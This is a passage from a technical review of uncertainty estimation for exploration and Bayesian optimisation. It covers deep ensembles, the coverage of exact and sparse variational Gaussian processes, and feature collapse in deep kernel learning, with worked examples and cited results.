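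Many settings can also represent the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that uncertainty about the weights can therefore persist with infinite data even though the variance of the predictions goes to zero. For a network with one hidden layer of exactly the right size, the posterior in that limit consists of point masses at the reorderings of the true weights, and an ensemble's limiting distribution has the same shape. If the network has spare neurons, the posterior is instead spread over continuous sets, because one neuron's contribution can be split among several in any proportion. Exploration needs only the uncertainty about predictions, so it can ignore this uncertainty about weights. But Rügamer finds that ensembles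 match the posterior in the infinite-data limit, where no uncertainty about predictions remains to guide exploration.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a frequentist justification for deep ensembles. They study classification. With two classes, the EIG after many observations is approximately the variance of the predicted probability $p$ divided by $2p(1-p)$. They prove that the bootstrap, which refits the model to randomly reweighted copies of the data, estimates this quantity correctly as the data grow. The bootstrap estimate splits into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed used in training. A deep ensemble measures only the seed part, which was the larger of the two in their deep-learning experiments.

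The theorem does not fully apply to the experiments, because it assumes a model whose best-fitting parameters are unique. If training reaches those parameters, the seed makes no difference. Jain and Bates illustrate the bootstrap with logistic regression, where it agrees closely with the Bayesian answer, but an ensemble of logistic regressions trained to convergence on the same data from different seeds would have no spread. In deep networks, the seed contributes a large part of the spread because these networks violate the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem cannot show that this part has the right size.

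### Spread collapses as models grow

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observes that when each member of an ensemble is itself an average of networks, disagreement between members goes to zero as the number of networks per member grows. In regression, averaging $m$ independent networks divides the variance by $m$, even though nothing more has been learned about the function.

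Kirsch split 24 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set into groups, from 24 single networks to 2 groups of 12. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed on images of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had never seen. Disagreement also became modestly worse at telling those images from familiar ones.

Something similar happens inside single networks. Kirsch trained ensembles of 10 networks on handwritten digits and found that disagreement fell as the networks became wider, even on unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Yet the disagreement became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so its ranking of images remained useful even though its scale collapsed. Kirsch reports that an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath found that results on the same kind of test deteriorated significantly for networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the ranking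 is not always preserved.

Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble, because its layers average over many units. To test this, Kirsch searched a single wide network for 10 different sub-networks that each still classified digits well. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as 10 separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch acknowledges that this result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

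Kirsch also links the collapse to tangent-kernel theory, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. The formula at the start of this section shows that this holds only if their starting functions are negligible. Otherwise part of $f_0$ remains after training, and the spread approaches a positive limit as width grows. The random-feature models of Dern and colleagues start from zero, so all their disagreement comes from finite width, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/(D-N-1)$ in the Gaussian case. How an ensemble's uncertainty changes with model size therefore depends partly on initialisation, which is unrelated to the function being explored.

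### From limit theorems to trained networks

A constant tangent kernel implies that the network's internal features do not change during training, a regime called lazy learning. Practical networks usually do learn features, and an ensemble's members may disagree because they learn different ones. The wide-network formulas leave out this source of disagreement. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not calculate corrections for finite width. Their proofs also assume training on squared error to convergence in infinitesimally small steps, whereas the standard ensemble recipe learns a noise variance as well and trains on small batches.

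As finite networks approach the limit, their fluctuations shrink as one over the width, but this rate alone does not determine how large the fluctuations are at a width of 256, or whether an error of that size would change which input scores highest. The toy experiment by He and colleagues shows that networks with 512 neurons per layer can be very close to the limit on 20 data points in one dimension, but this is weak evidence about a larger problem.

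Dern and colleagues tested their theory on three-layer networks trained on 12,000 housing records. Once the members were wide enough to fit the data exactly, at a width of about 80, an ensemble's predictions came close to those of a single large network, as expected. But two large ensembles trained from different starting points resembled each other more than two large single networks did, a difference the theory does not predict. They suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate.

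Even where a theorem guarantees an exact posterior, the prior is the one implied by the architecture. In classification, He and colleagues had to tune the scale of the training targets to match that of the untrainable function $\delta$, and found that this setting could trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones. A GP user faces the same problem in choosing a length-scale, but a length-scale describes how quickly the function varies, and it is much harder to tell what prior a given width, depth and activation function imply.

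## Theory: coverage of exact and variational Gaussian processes

An ensemble's failure to match a GP's variance matters only if the GP's variance is a good guide. GP intervals have exactly their stated coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior. For the one function a search explores, coverage can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on how well the kernel suits it. Variational GPs add approximation error, which widens the intervals in some places and narrows them in others.

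### Coverage on average and coverage of one function

If the unknown function $f$ is drawn from the GP prior, with the same kernel and noise variance that the model uses, then the posterior at $x$ is the true distribution of $f(x)$ given the data, and a 95% interval contains $f(x)$ with probability 95%. This also holds when a rule chooses inputs adaptively. As Srinivas and colleagues note in their proofs, the past outcomes determine every input the rule has chosen, so $f(x)$ given those outcomes still follows the posterior Gaussian.

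The true maximiser, however, depends on $f$ and not just on the data, so a search needs a band that contains the whole function at every step. Srinivas and colleagues construct one by summing the probabilities that the function falls outside the band over all candidates and steps. For $|D|$ candidates and a total failure probability of $\delta$, the squared multiplier on the standard deviation at step $t$ is $\beta_t = 2\ln(|D|\,\pi^2 t^2 / 6\delta)$. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.1$, the band extends 4.4 standard deviations on each side at step 1 and 6.2 at step 100. In simulations with these settings, the search improved when they divided $\beta_t$ by five, which reduces the band to 2.8 standard deviations on each side at step 100.

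The 95% coverage is an average over many functions, and most of them individually have coverage close to 0 or 100%. In the earlier example, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01, length-scale 1 and one observation $y$ at $x = 0$, the 95% interval at $x = 0.5$ is $0.87y \pm 0.94$. Suppose $f(0) = 1$. Over repeated draws of the noise in $y$, the interval almost always contains the true value if $f(0.5) = 0.8$ and almost never does if $f(0.5) = -0.5$.

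Splitting the posterior variance into two parts shows why:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{noise}}\big[\mu(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \text{prior}}\big[\mathrm{bias}_f(x)^2\big].$$

The first part is the variance of the posterior mean when the same measurements are repeated with fresh noise. The second is the squared bias of the mean, averaged over functions from the prior. In the example they are 0.008 and 0.221, so almost all the variance comes from the average squared bias. For a fixed function, the squared bias is a fixed number that may be much larger or smaller than this average.

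More data do not make the two kinds of coverage agree. Travis and Ray (2023), in *Pointwise uncertainty quantification for sparse variational Gaussian process regression*, analysed intervals at a single input for a one-dimensional GP prior based on Brownian motion. They measured smoothness by the exponent $\alpha$ for which $|f(x) - f(x')|$ grows no faster than $|x-x'|^\alpha$. When the function is smoother than the prior, the bias becomes negligible and the variance that noise adds to the posterior mean is half the posterior variance. The intervals are therefore too wide by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and 95% intervals contain the true value 99.4% of the time. When the function is rougher than the prior, coverage can fall to zero. When their smoothness matches, coverage can be anything from nearly zero to 99.4%, depending on the function.

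Their simulations tested 90% intervals at the sharp point of $|x - 0.5|^\alpha$, where the function is hardest to estimate. The priors were set up for functions of smoothness 0.5, and the exact GP had the following coverage.

| Prior | Smoother function ($\alpha = 1$, 1,000 points) | Matching function ($\alpha = 0.5$, 1,000 points) | Rougher function ($\alpha = 0.3$, 500 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
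| Brownian motion | 98% | 74% | 25% |
| Matérn | 98% | 84% | 47% |
| Squared-exponential | 91% | 88% | 71% |

The squared-exponential kernel, with a length-scale chosen to shrink as data accumulate, does better on rough functions here mainly because its intervals are about 60% wider than those from Brownian motion. With a fixed length-scale, it assumes a much smoother function than the other two. For exploration, a prior that is somewhat too rough is safer than one that is too smooth, because its intervals are wider than necessary but still contain the truth.

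### A band for one unknown function

A guarantee for a fixed function needs some limit on how poorly the function can match the kernel, usually a bound on its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of weighted sums $f = \sum_i a_i k(x_i, \cdot)$ and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\lVert f \rVert_k^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)$, which is large for functions that change quickly relative to the kernel's length-scale. In the example, a function with $f(0) = 1$ and $f(0.5) = 0.8$ can have a norm as small as 1.02, while one with $f(0) = 1$ and $f(0.5) = -0.5$ has a norm of at least 3.10.

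Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound of this kind for a function with $\lVert f \rVert_k \le B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $x$ and every step $t$ at once,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(x) - f(x)| \le \Big(B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}\Big)\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

$B$ covers the bias, which is at most $\lVert f \rVert_k\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. In the example, the function that falls to $-0.5$ has a bias of 1.37 at $x = 0.5$, just under the limit of $3.10 \times 0.48 = 1.49$. The remaining terms cover the noise. The noise scale $R$ is defined so that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The maximum information gain $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that any $t-1$ observations could give about the function, and it measures how many directions the noise can shift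 the estimate in. The failure probability $\delta$ has only a small effect because it enters through a logarithm.

Choosing inputs adaptively complicates the noise term. A search that abandons an input after a reading that is too low never corrects that reading, but it measures inputs with readings that are too high again. Low errors therefore survive more often than high ones, and formulas for independently chosen inputs no longer apply. Chowdhury and Gopalan use a self-normalised inequality, which bounds the accumulated noise relative to a quantity that grows with the data. It requires only that each new noise term be sub-Gaussian given everything that came before, so the next input can depend on all earlier outcomes.

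The original theorem for a fixed function, by Srinivas and colleagues, also allows points to be chosen adaptively but gives a much wider band. With $B = 2$, a noise scale of 1, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, its multiplier at step 100 is about 994, compared with 7.2 for the newer bound. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) calls the original bound "quite loose".

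Later papers also study adaptive data. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) uses self-normalised bounds to improve the analysis of the UCB rule. In *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025) consider outcomes whose mean is a nonlinear function of $f$, such as counts or yes-or-no results. They explain why existing self-normalised inequalities do not give tight guarantees for such outcomes, and prove a new one that does not depend on the dimension of the kernel's feature space.

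The fixed-function theorem does not imply the average-case one, because a function drawn from the prior has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, as Srinivas and colleagues note. Its squared norm is a sum of infinitely many terms, each with mean 1, so no finite $B$ bounds the norm. The guarantee for every function with bounded norm also has a larger bound on regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, the first analysis of GP-UCB gave regret bounds after $T$ steps of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ for functions from the prior and $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ for a fixed function, ignoring logarithms.

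The bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan also differs from the GP's ordinary credible band. They compute $\sigma_{t-1}$ with a noise variance slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is, and describe the GP as "only an aid to algorithm design". In the example, their standard deviation at the observed point would be about 0.71, while the ordinary posterior gives 0.10. The theorem therefore guarantees coverage for a specially constructed band and does not directly apply to the 95% interval that GP software prints.

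It also assumes that the kernel, $B$ and $R$ are known. Repeated measurements can inform $R$, but $B$ also depends on the function where it has not been observed. Srinivas and colleagues suggest guessing a value for $B$ and doubling it, which helps only if the kernel is right. Chowdhury and Gopalan tested two standard benchmark functions without knowing a suitable kernel, and found that two rules based on the chance or size of an improvement beat both UCB and Thompson sampling. They conjecture that UCB and Thompson sampling are less robust to the choice of kernel.

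### When the length-scale is too long

To calculate the effect of a wrong kernel in the one-observation example, suppose the function comes from a GP with length-scale 1 but the model uses a different length-scale. The model's 95% intervals then have the following coverage.

| Model's length-scale | Coverage at $x = 0.5$ | Coverage at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 95% |
| 1 (correct) | 95% | 95% |
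| 3 | 56% | 68% |

A length-scale that is too long amounts to assuming that the function changes slowly. The standard deviation at $x = 0.5$ is therefore only 0.19, while the mean stays too close to the observed value and the typical error grows to 0.49. A length-scale that is too short discards useful correlations, but the band remains wide enough.

In one dimension this error does not change how inputs rank by variance, but in several dimensions even an exact GP can get both the ranking and the coverage wrong. Suppose the true length-scale is 1 in both of two dimensions and the only observation is at the origin. The correct posterior variances at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are 0.90 and 0.64. If the model uses a length-scale of 3 in the first dimension, the variance at $(1.5, 0)$ drops to 0.23, and a search for the more informative of the two inputs wrongly chooses $(0, 1)$.

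Practitioners usually set the length-scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that this often gives overconfident bands when data are few, because short and long length-scales then explain the observations about equally well. A search has few data at the start, when reliable uncertainty estimates matter most.

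Their correction treats the length-scales as unknown and gives them a prior of their own. From the resulting posterior they take a lower and an upper value for each length-scale, $\ell'$ and $\ell''$, which together contain the true ones with high probability. The corrected band keeps the ordinary mean but uses the standard deviation for the short length-scales, $\sigma_{\ell'}(x)$, times

$$c\left(\max_{\ell' \le \ell \le \ell''} \beta^{1/2}(\ell) + \frac{2\lVert y \rVert}{\sigma_n}\right), \qquad c^2 = \prod_i \frac{\ell''_i}{\ell'_i}.$$

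Here $\beta^{1/2}(\ell)$ is the multiplier that would be valid if $\ell$ were known. The term with $\lVert y \rVert$ accounts for the shift in the mean between one length-scale and another, and $c$ accounts for the change in the standard deviation. With 100 outcomes of typical size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the term with $\lVert y \rVert$ alone is 200. With ten dimensions and a twofold uncertainty in each length-scale, $c$ is 32. The guarantee is valid, but the resulting intervals are far too wide to guide a search.

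For their experiments, Capone and colleagues therefore kept the short length-scales and replaced the multiplier with a fixed $\beta = 2$, which in their formula gives a band of 1.41 standard deviations. If the Gaussian model were correct, about 16% of outcomes would fall outside this band. With 50 training points on Boston house prices, 41% of test points fell outside the band for the ordinary GP, 36% for a GP that averages over length-scales, and 19% for the corrected GP. With 850 points from a robot arm, the rates were 98%, 76% and 8%. The comparison favours the correction, but it overstates how badly the ordinary GP estimates the function itself, because it checks a band for the function against noisy outcomes. With a lot of data the band becomes narrower than the noise, so many outcomes would fall outside even a perfect band.

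A simpler remedy may be enough when the goal is search rather than safety. Capone and colleagues describe a method by Berkenkamp and others that gradually shortens the length-scales during the search, so it converges to the maximum even when the initial length-scales were too long.

### What inducing points do to the band

A variational GP can inherit all these errors from its kernel, and it adds one of its own. Let $u$ be the function's values at $m$ inducing points. Write $K_{uu}$ for their prior covariance matrix, $K_{uf} = K_{fu}^\top$ for their covariances with the function's values at the observed inputs, and $k_{xu} = k_{ux}^\top$ for those with $f(x)$. Nieman, Szabo and van Zanten (2022), in *Uncertainty quantification for sparse spectral variational approximations in Gaussian process regression*, give the best approximation of this form:

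$$\mu_m(x) = k_{xu}\big(\sigma_n^2 K_{uu} + K_{uf}K_{fu}\big)^{-1}K_{uf}\,y,$$

$$\sigma_m^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_{xu}K_{uu}^{-1}k_{ux} + k_{xu}\big(K_{uu} + \sigma_n^{-2}K_{uf}K_{fu}\big)^{-1}k_{ux}.$$

The first two terms of the variance give the uncertainty about $f(x)$ that would remain if the values at the inducing points were known exactly. They do not involve the data. The last term is the uncertainty at $x$ that comes from not knowing those values exactly. Far from every inducing point, $k_{xu}$ is close to zero, so the mean returns to zero and the band widens to its prior width, even if there are many observations nearby.

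At an inducing point the first two terms cancel, leaving only the last. An observation at $x_i$ is the sum of the part of $f(x_i)$ that the inducing values predict, a remainder that they do not, and noise. The variational formula includes the noise but omits the remainder, so it overstates how precisely each observation measures $u$. The variational variance at an inducing point is therefore never larger than the exact variance, and it is smaller whenever the remainder affects the exact variance.

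For a deliberately bad case, put the single observation of the running example at 0.5 and a single inducing point at 0.

| | Exact variance | Variational variance | Exact EIG (nats) | Variational EIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (inducing point) | 0.229 | 0.013 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| $x = 0.5$ (observation) | 0.010 | 0.231 | 0.34 | 1.59 |

The variational model is most certain at the inducing point and much less certain at the observation. Its 95% interval at 0 contains the truth only 32% of the time on average over the prior, and choosing the next measurement by its expected information gain would repeat the one already made. Moving the inducing point to 0.5 would restore the exact posterior. Fitting normally moves inducing points toward good positions, but it cannot place one at every observation when there are many more observations than inducing points.

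Fitting can also hide the problem by changing the noise estimate. *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2019) notes that fitting the kernel's parameters together with the approximation tends to overestimate the noise variance. The model then treats variation as noise when it has too few inducing points to represent it, which lowers the estimated information gain from every input. Using enough inducing points practically eliminates the bias.

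### How many inducing points are enough

Burt and colleagues measure the approximation's error by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact posterior, which is zero only if the two are identical. Let $\tau$ be the sum, over all observed inputs, of the prior variance that the inducing points leave unexplained. If the outcomes come from the model, the expected divergence lies between $\tau/2\sigma_n^2$ and $\tau/\sigma_n^2$. In the bad example above, the expected divergence is between 11 and 22 nats. The sum grows with every observation, so an approximation with a fixed number of inducing points becomes less accurate as a search collects data, even if all its inputs lie in the same region.

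The required number of inducing points depends on how smooth the kernel is. For the squared-exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, growth as $(\log N)^d$ is enough, where $N$ is the number of observations. For a one-dimensional Matérn kernel of order 3/2, which is rougher, the number must grow slightly faster than $N^{1/3}$ for the proof to work. With $N = 10{,}000$ and constant factors left out, $(\log N)^d$ is about 9 in one dimension, 85 in two and 7,200 in four. In five dimensions it exceeds $N$, so the theorem guarantees no saving at that size. The 20 inducing points in the one-dimensional demonstration by Caron and colleagues were probably ample for a smooth kernel, but they are little evidence about problems with more dimensions.

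A small divergence between the variational and exact posteriors guarantees that their error bars are close. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2020) proves that if twice the divergence is at most $\varepsilon \le 1/5$, then at every input the variational mean is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ exact standard deviations of the exact mean, and the variational variance is within a fraction $\sqrt{3\varepsilon}$ of the exact variance. A divergence of 0.005 nats therefore limits the error in the mean to 0.1 standard deviations and the error in the variance to 17%.

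The growth rates assume that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a search does not choose its inputs that way. Instead, one can check the approximation during the search by computing upper and lower bounds on the marginal likelihood of the data collected so far. Both bounds take little compute, and the gap between them limits the divergence. Burt and colleagues warn that the more common check, adding inducing points until the lower bound stops improving, does not guarantee a good approximation.

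### Coverage of the approximate band

A variational GP can cover the truth well even when it is far from the exact posterior. Nieman and colleagues used the function's coefficients on the kernel's $m$ most important components as inducing variables, instead of its values at points. The approximate posterior variance includes the full prior variance of every component left out, which no amount of data reduces. For functions at least as smooth as the prior, they proved that a slightly enlarged credible region contains the truth with probability tending to one, however many variables the approximation uses. For rougher functions, coverage can tend to zero, as it does for an exact GP.

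Using fewer inducing variables can improve coverage, but it makes the mean less accurate and the band wider. Nieman and colleagues showed that, for kernels like the squared-exponential whose length-scale shrinks as data accumulate, coverage tends to one for any bounded function when there are too few variables. Their theory gives a threshold of $n^{d/(d+2\beta)}$ variables for a function of smoothness $\beta$, below which the estimate converges more slowly than it could. In a simulation with 2,500 observations, the threshold was 50. With 30 variables the bands were much too wide, and with 60 they mostly resembled the exact ones. *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) reports the same pattern for a Matérn kernel, where 10 variables gave a mean that was far too smooth and bands that were too wide.

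They also tried ordinary inducing points and found bands about as wide as the exact ones at those points and wider elsewhere. This agrees with the formula, which allows the bands to be too narrow at the inducing points but does not determine by how much. The narrowing was evidently slight in these simulations. Such bands would rarely miss the truth, but they could still misdirect a search, because they are widest away from the inducing points, which may be places that do have data.

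Nieman and colleagues prove coverage for a region that limits the average error over all inputs, so the band can still fail at a particular input. Travis and Ray obtained results for single inputs using related inducing variables, which are weighted sums of the function's values at all observed inputs. With these variables, the variance is never smaller than the exact variance at any input, and given enough of them the coverage has the same limits as for the exact GP. In the simulations with 500 or 1,000 observations described earlier, between 106 and 316 variables reproduced the exact coverage to two decimal places, including where that coverage was poor. The divergence from the exact posterior still grows without limit as data accumulate in this setting, so a small divergence is sufficient but not necessary for good intervals.

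Neither analysis allows the inputs to depend on earlier outcomes. Travis and Ray describe the result closest to a real search, by Vakili and colleagues (2021). In a bandit-like setting, if the function has a bounded RKHS norm, a sparse GP's band is guaranteed to contain it after widening by a factor that depends on the approximation error and the norm bound. Travis and Ray suspect the widening is unnecessary because their own bands were already conservative, but they could not extend their proof to that setting.

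A valid band of this kind is enough for a regret guarantee, because Srinivas and colleagues' argument for exact GPs requires only that the band contain the function. The UCB rule picks the input with the highest upper limit, so the function's maximum cannot exceed that limit, and the value at the chosen input cannot be below its lower limit. The loss at each step is therefore at most the width of the band at the chosen input. The guarantee also holds for a sparse GP with a correctly widened band, but the extra width weakens it. If the band is too narrow at the true maximum, the maximum may exceed the chosen input's upper limit, and the argument fails.

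## Deep kernels: how a learned input map can shrink uncertainty

A variational GP approximates the posterior for a kernel the user has chosen, whereas a deep kernel learns most of the kernel from the data. The formula for the posterior variance stays exact, but it measures distance from the data after a neural network has transformed the inputs. An unexplored input can therefore get a low variance if the network maps it close to the data.

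### An exact variance on learned features

Write $g$ for the network and $k$ for an ordinary kernel, such as the squared-exponential. The deep kernel is

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big).$$

With $g$ fixed, the usual formulas give the exact posterior of a GP whose inputs are the features $g(x)$. But the network's weights are kernel parameters, and training picks a single value for each. The posterior variance therefore omits uncertainty about $g$, even at inputs far from the training data.

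In the one-observation example, the variance is 0.98 at $x = 2$ and 0.64 at $x = 1$, so a search for the more informative of the two picks $x = 2$. Suppose a network leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but maps 2 to the feature value 0.5. The variance at $x = 2$ falls to 0.23, and its expected information gain (EIG) falls from 2.30 nats to 1.59. The search now picks $x = 1$, whose EIG is 2.08 nats. The mean at $x = 2$ is also wrong, at 0.87 times the observed outcome instead of 0.13 times. If the function really comes from the original GP, the 95% interval at $x = 2$ contains the truth only 55% of the time.

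Rescaling the standard deviation cannot restore the ranking. The error can also persist, because only data near $x = 2$ would force the network to separate that input from the others, and the low variance keeps the search from sampling there.

This failure is called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network trained to tell the clusters apart mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed among the points of one.

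### Why training pulls points together

Deep kernels usually learn their weights by maximising the marginal likelihood of the observed outcomes. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert \;-\; \tfrac12\, y^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y .$$

The first term penalizes complexity and is smaller when the kernel makes the points more strongly correlated. The second measures how well the model fits the data. With only a few kernel parameters, the two terms usually balance well enough to prevent overfitting. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) argue in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that this protection fails when the kernel contains a whole network.

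"The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning" writes the kernel as a signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ times a correlation and proves that, at the best value of $\sigma_f^2$, the data-fit term equals $-N/2$ for $N$ observations. Trained kernels therefore differ only in the complexity penalty, which a flexible network can reduce by correlating all the points, including unrelated ones.

They tested this on 200 observations in one dimension, using a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. The data-fit term settled near $-100$ in five runs, as the theorem predicts. The deep kernel's correlations were close to one across the whole input range. Its fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly, whereas an ordinary GP fitted the data smoothly. The same network trained on squared error, with no GP, overfitted less than the deep kernel.

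The inventors of deep kernel learning dispute the explanation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best $\sigma_f^2$ itself depends on the kernel. Substituting it gives, again up to a constant,

$$-\frac N2\log\frac{y^\top(\hat K+sI)^{-1}y}{N} \;-\; \frac12\log\lvert\hat K+sI\rvert ,$$

where $\hat K$ holds the correlations and $s$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. The first term is a data-fit term again. If the original argument were complete, they add, an ordinary GP would always choose a huge length-scale and its fits would look like straight lines.

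With the correction, the expression for two noise-free observations with correlation $\rho$ and equal outcomes is $\tfrac12\log\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. If the outcomes are 1 and $-1$, the expression has the opposite sign, so correlating the points is heavily penalised. The marginal likelihood therefore rewards correlating points with similar outcomes, however far apart their inputs are, rather than correlating all points.

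An ordinary GP chooses a huge length-scale when the data lie on a straight line, but a flexible enough network can put almost any data on a straight line by mapping each input to a multiple of its own outcome. With four or more noise-free observations, shrinking those features together then raises the marginal likelihood without limit. So Wilson and colleagues are right about the algebra, but the restored term restrains a kernel with one length-scale far more than a kernel with thousands of weights. They report no new experiments in their reply, and they accept that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise badly.

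### Overfitting on real data

Ober and colleagues found the same problem on five standard regression data sets. Deep kernels trained on all the data at each step overfitted drastically, in most cases more than plain networks did. Training on small random batches helped a great deal, although it usually gave a worse value of the objective. On a data set about the energy efficiency of buildings, the objective fell from 3.01 nats per observation with full batches to 1.21 with small ones, but the small-batch model generally predicted better. They conclude that deep kernels often work because of the noise in small-batch training rather than the marginal likelihood.

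A larger experiment predicted people's ages from photographs, with 20,000 images for training. The network first trained alone and then jointly with a variational GP. Doubling the batch size had these effects on the joint model:

| | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, per image (higher is better) | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Test error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Log-likelihood on training images | 1.20 | 1.60 |
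| Log-likelihood on test images | −4.74 | −10.43 |

The predictions improved, but the probabilities attached to them got much worse. With three runs each, the drop in test log-likelihood is less than two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best. The evidence is firmer on the CIFAR-10 image set, where log-likelihood fell from −1.13 to −1.45 with standard errors of 0.01 or less. These tests check uncertainty on inputs like the training data, and van Amersfoort and colleagues note that such tests can miss feature collapse, which harms uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

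### Networks that preserve distance

One remedy restricts the network so that it cannot bring distant inputs together. A map is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$a\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The lower bound limits collapse, and the upper bound keeps the function smooth. The protection against collapse depends on $a$. In the example, the map must place $x = 2$ at least $2a$ from the observation, so the variance there is at least $1 - e^{-4a^2}/1.01$. With $a = 0.5$ the variance is at least 0.64, but $a = 0.25$ still allows the collapse to 0.23.

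DUE, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, uses residual blocks, which add a correction $h(x)$ to their input $x$, and spectral normalisation, which caps how much each layer can stretch distances. If $h$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, a block preserves at least a fraction $1 - c$ of any distance. In their small experiments the cap was 0.95 over four layers, which guarantees only $0.05^4$, or about six millionths, of the original distance. On CIFAR-10 they raised the cap to 3 to preserve accuracy, but this bound no longer holds above 1. They acknowledge that their uncertainty has no guarantee of being correct and that the network's downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz, so any success is empirical.

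Deep kernels scored higher with the constraint on a test of how well their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One earlier deep kernel went from 0.498 to 0.959, and another from 0.876 to 0.958. The comparison also changed the type of network, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.967 but took five times the computation.

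A regression test on about 750 medical records is more relevant to search. Models predicted the effect of a treatment and passed their most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. DUE's error was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it passed on random cases instead. For an ensemble of five networks, the corresponding errors were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE's ranking of cases by uncertainty was therefore at least as useful as the ensemble's.

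Strict distance preservation would also defeat the purpose of a deep kernel, which is to replace a poor notion of distance with a better one. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes leaving training unconstrained, finding an intermediate layer that already preserves distances well enough, and attaching the GP or another distance-aware model there. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested single-network methods of this general kind and found that they detect unfamiliar data well but are poorly calibrated when the data gradually shift. A search causes such a shift whenever it moves into a new region.

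### Averaging over networks, or freezing one

A Bayesian treatment of the network adds the omitted uncertainty about $g$ to the variance. Suppose that half the plausible networks map $x = 2$ to 0.5, the other half leave it at 2, and the observed outcome is 1. The average of the two variances is 0.61, and the difference between the two means adds 0.14. The total, 0.74, exceeds the 0.64 at $x = 1$, so the search chooses $x = 2$ again.

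Ober and colleagues did this for their 200-point problem with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The overfitting disappeared, and the uncertainty outside the data became even larger than the ordinary GP's. That method is too slow for large data sets, so for images they used a faster sampler that adds noise to the training steps. On the age task, it raised the deep kernel's test log-likelihood to 0.42, close to the 0.39 of a plain network treated the same way. On CIFAR-10, it raised the log-likelihood only from −1.13 with ordinary deep-kernel training to −1.11. The approach also loses the deep kernel's main advantage over an ensemble, since each prediction needs many networks.

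Freezing the network after ordinary training is simpler, because maximizing the marginal likelihood then adjusts only a few parameters. In the large-batch image tests above, frozen networks gave better test log-likelihoods than jointly trained ones. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) applies the idea to models of the forces between atoms, using a GP to correct a pretrained network's predictions. A kernel built on that network's features gave better 90% coverage than the other kernels tested, including those built on hand-designed descriptors and untrained networks.

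Another option is to change the objective. Wilson and colleagues recommend the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores some of the observations given the rest, and cite evidence that it helps most on small data sets. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) trains on a conditional objective without observation noise and speculates that this discourages collapse. A collapsed kernel is overconfident about the function, which a large fitted noise variance would otherwise hide.

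### Fewer inducing points

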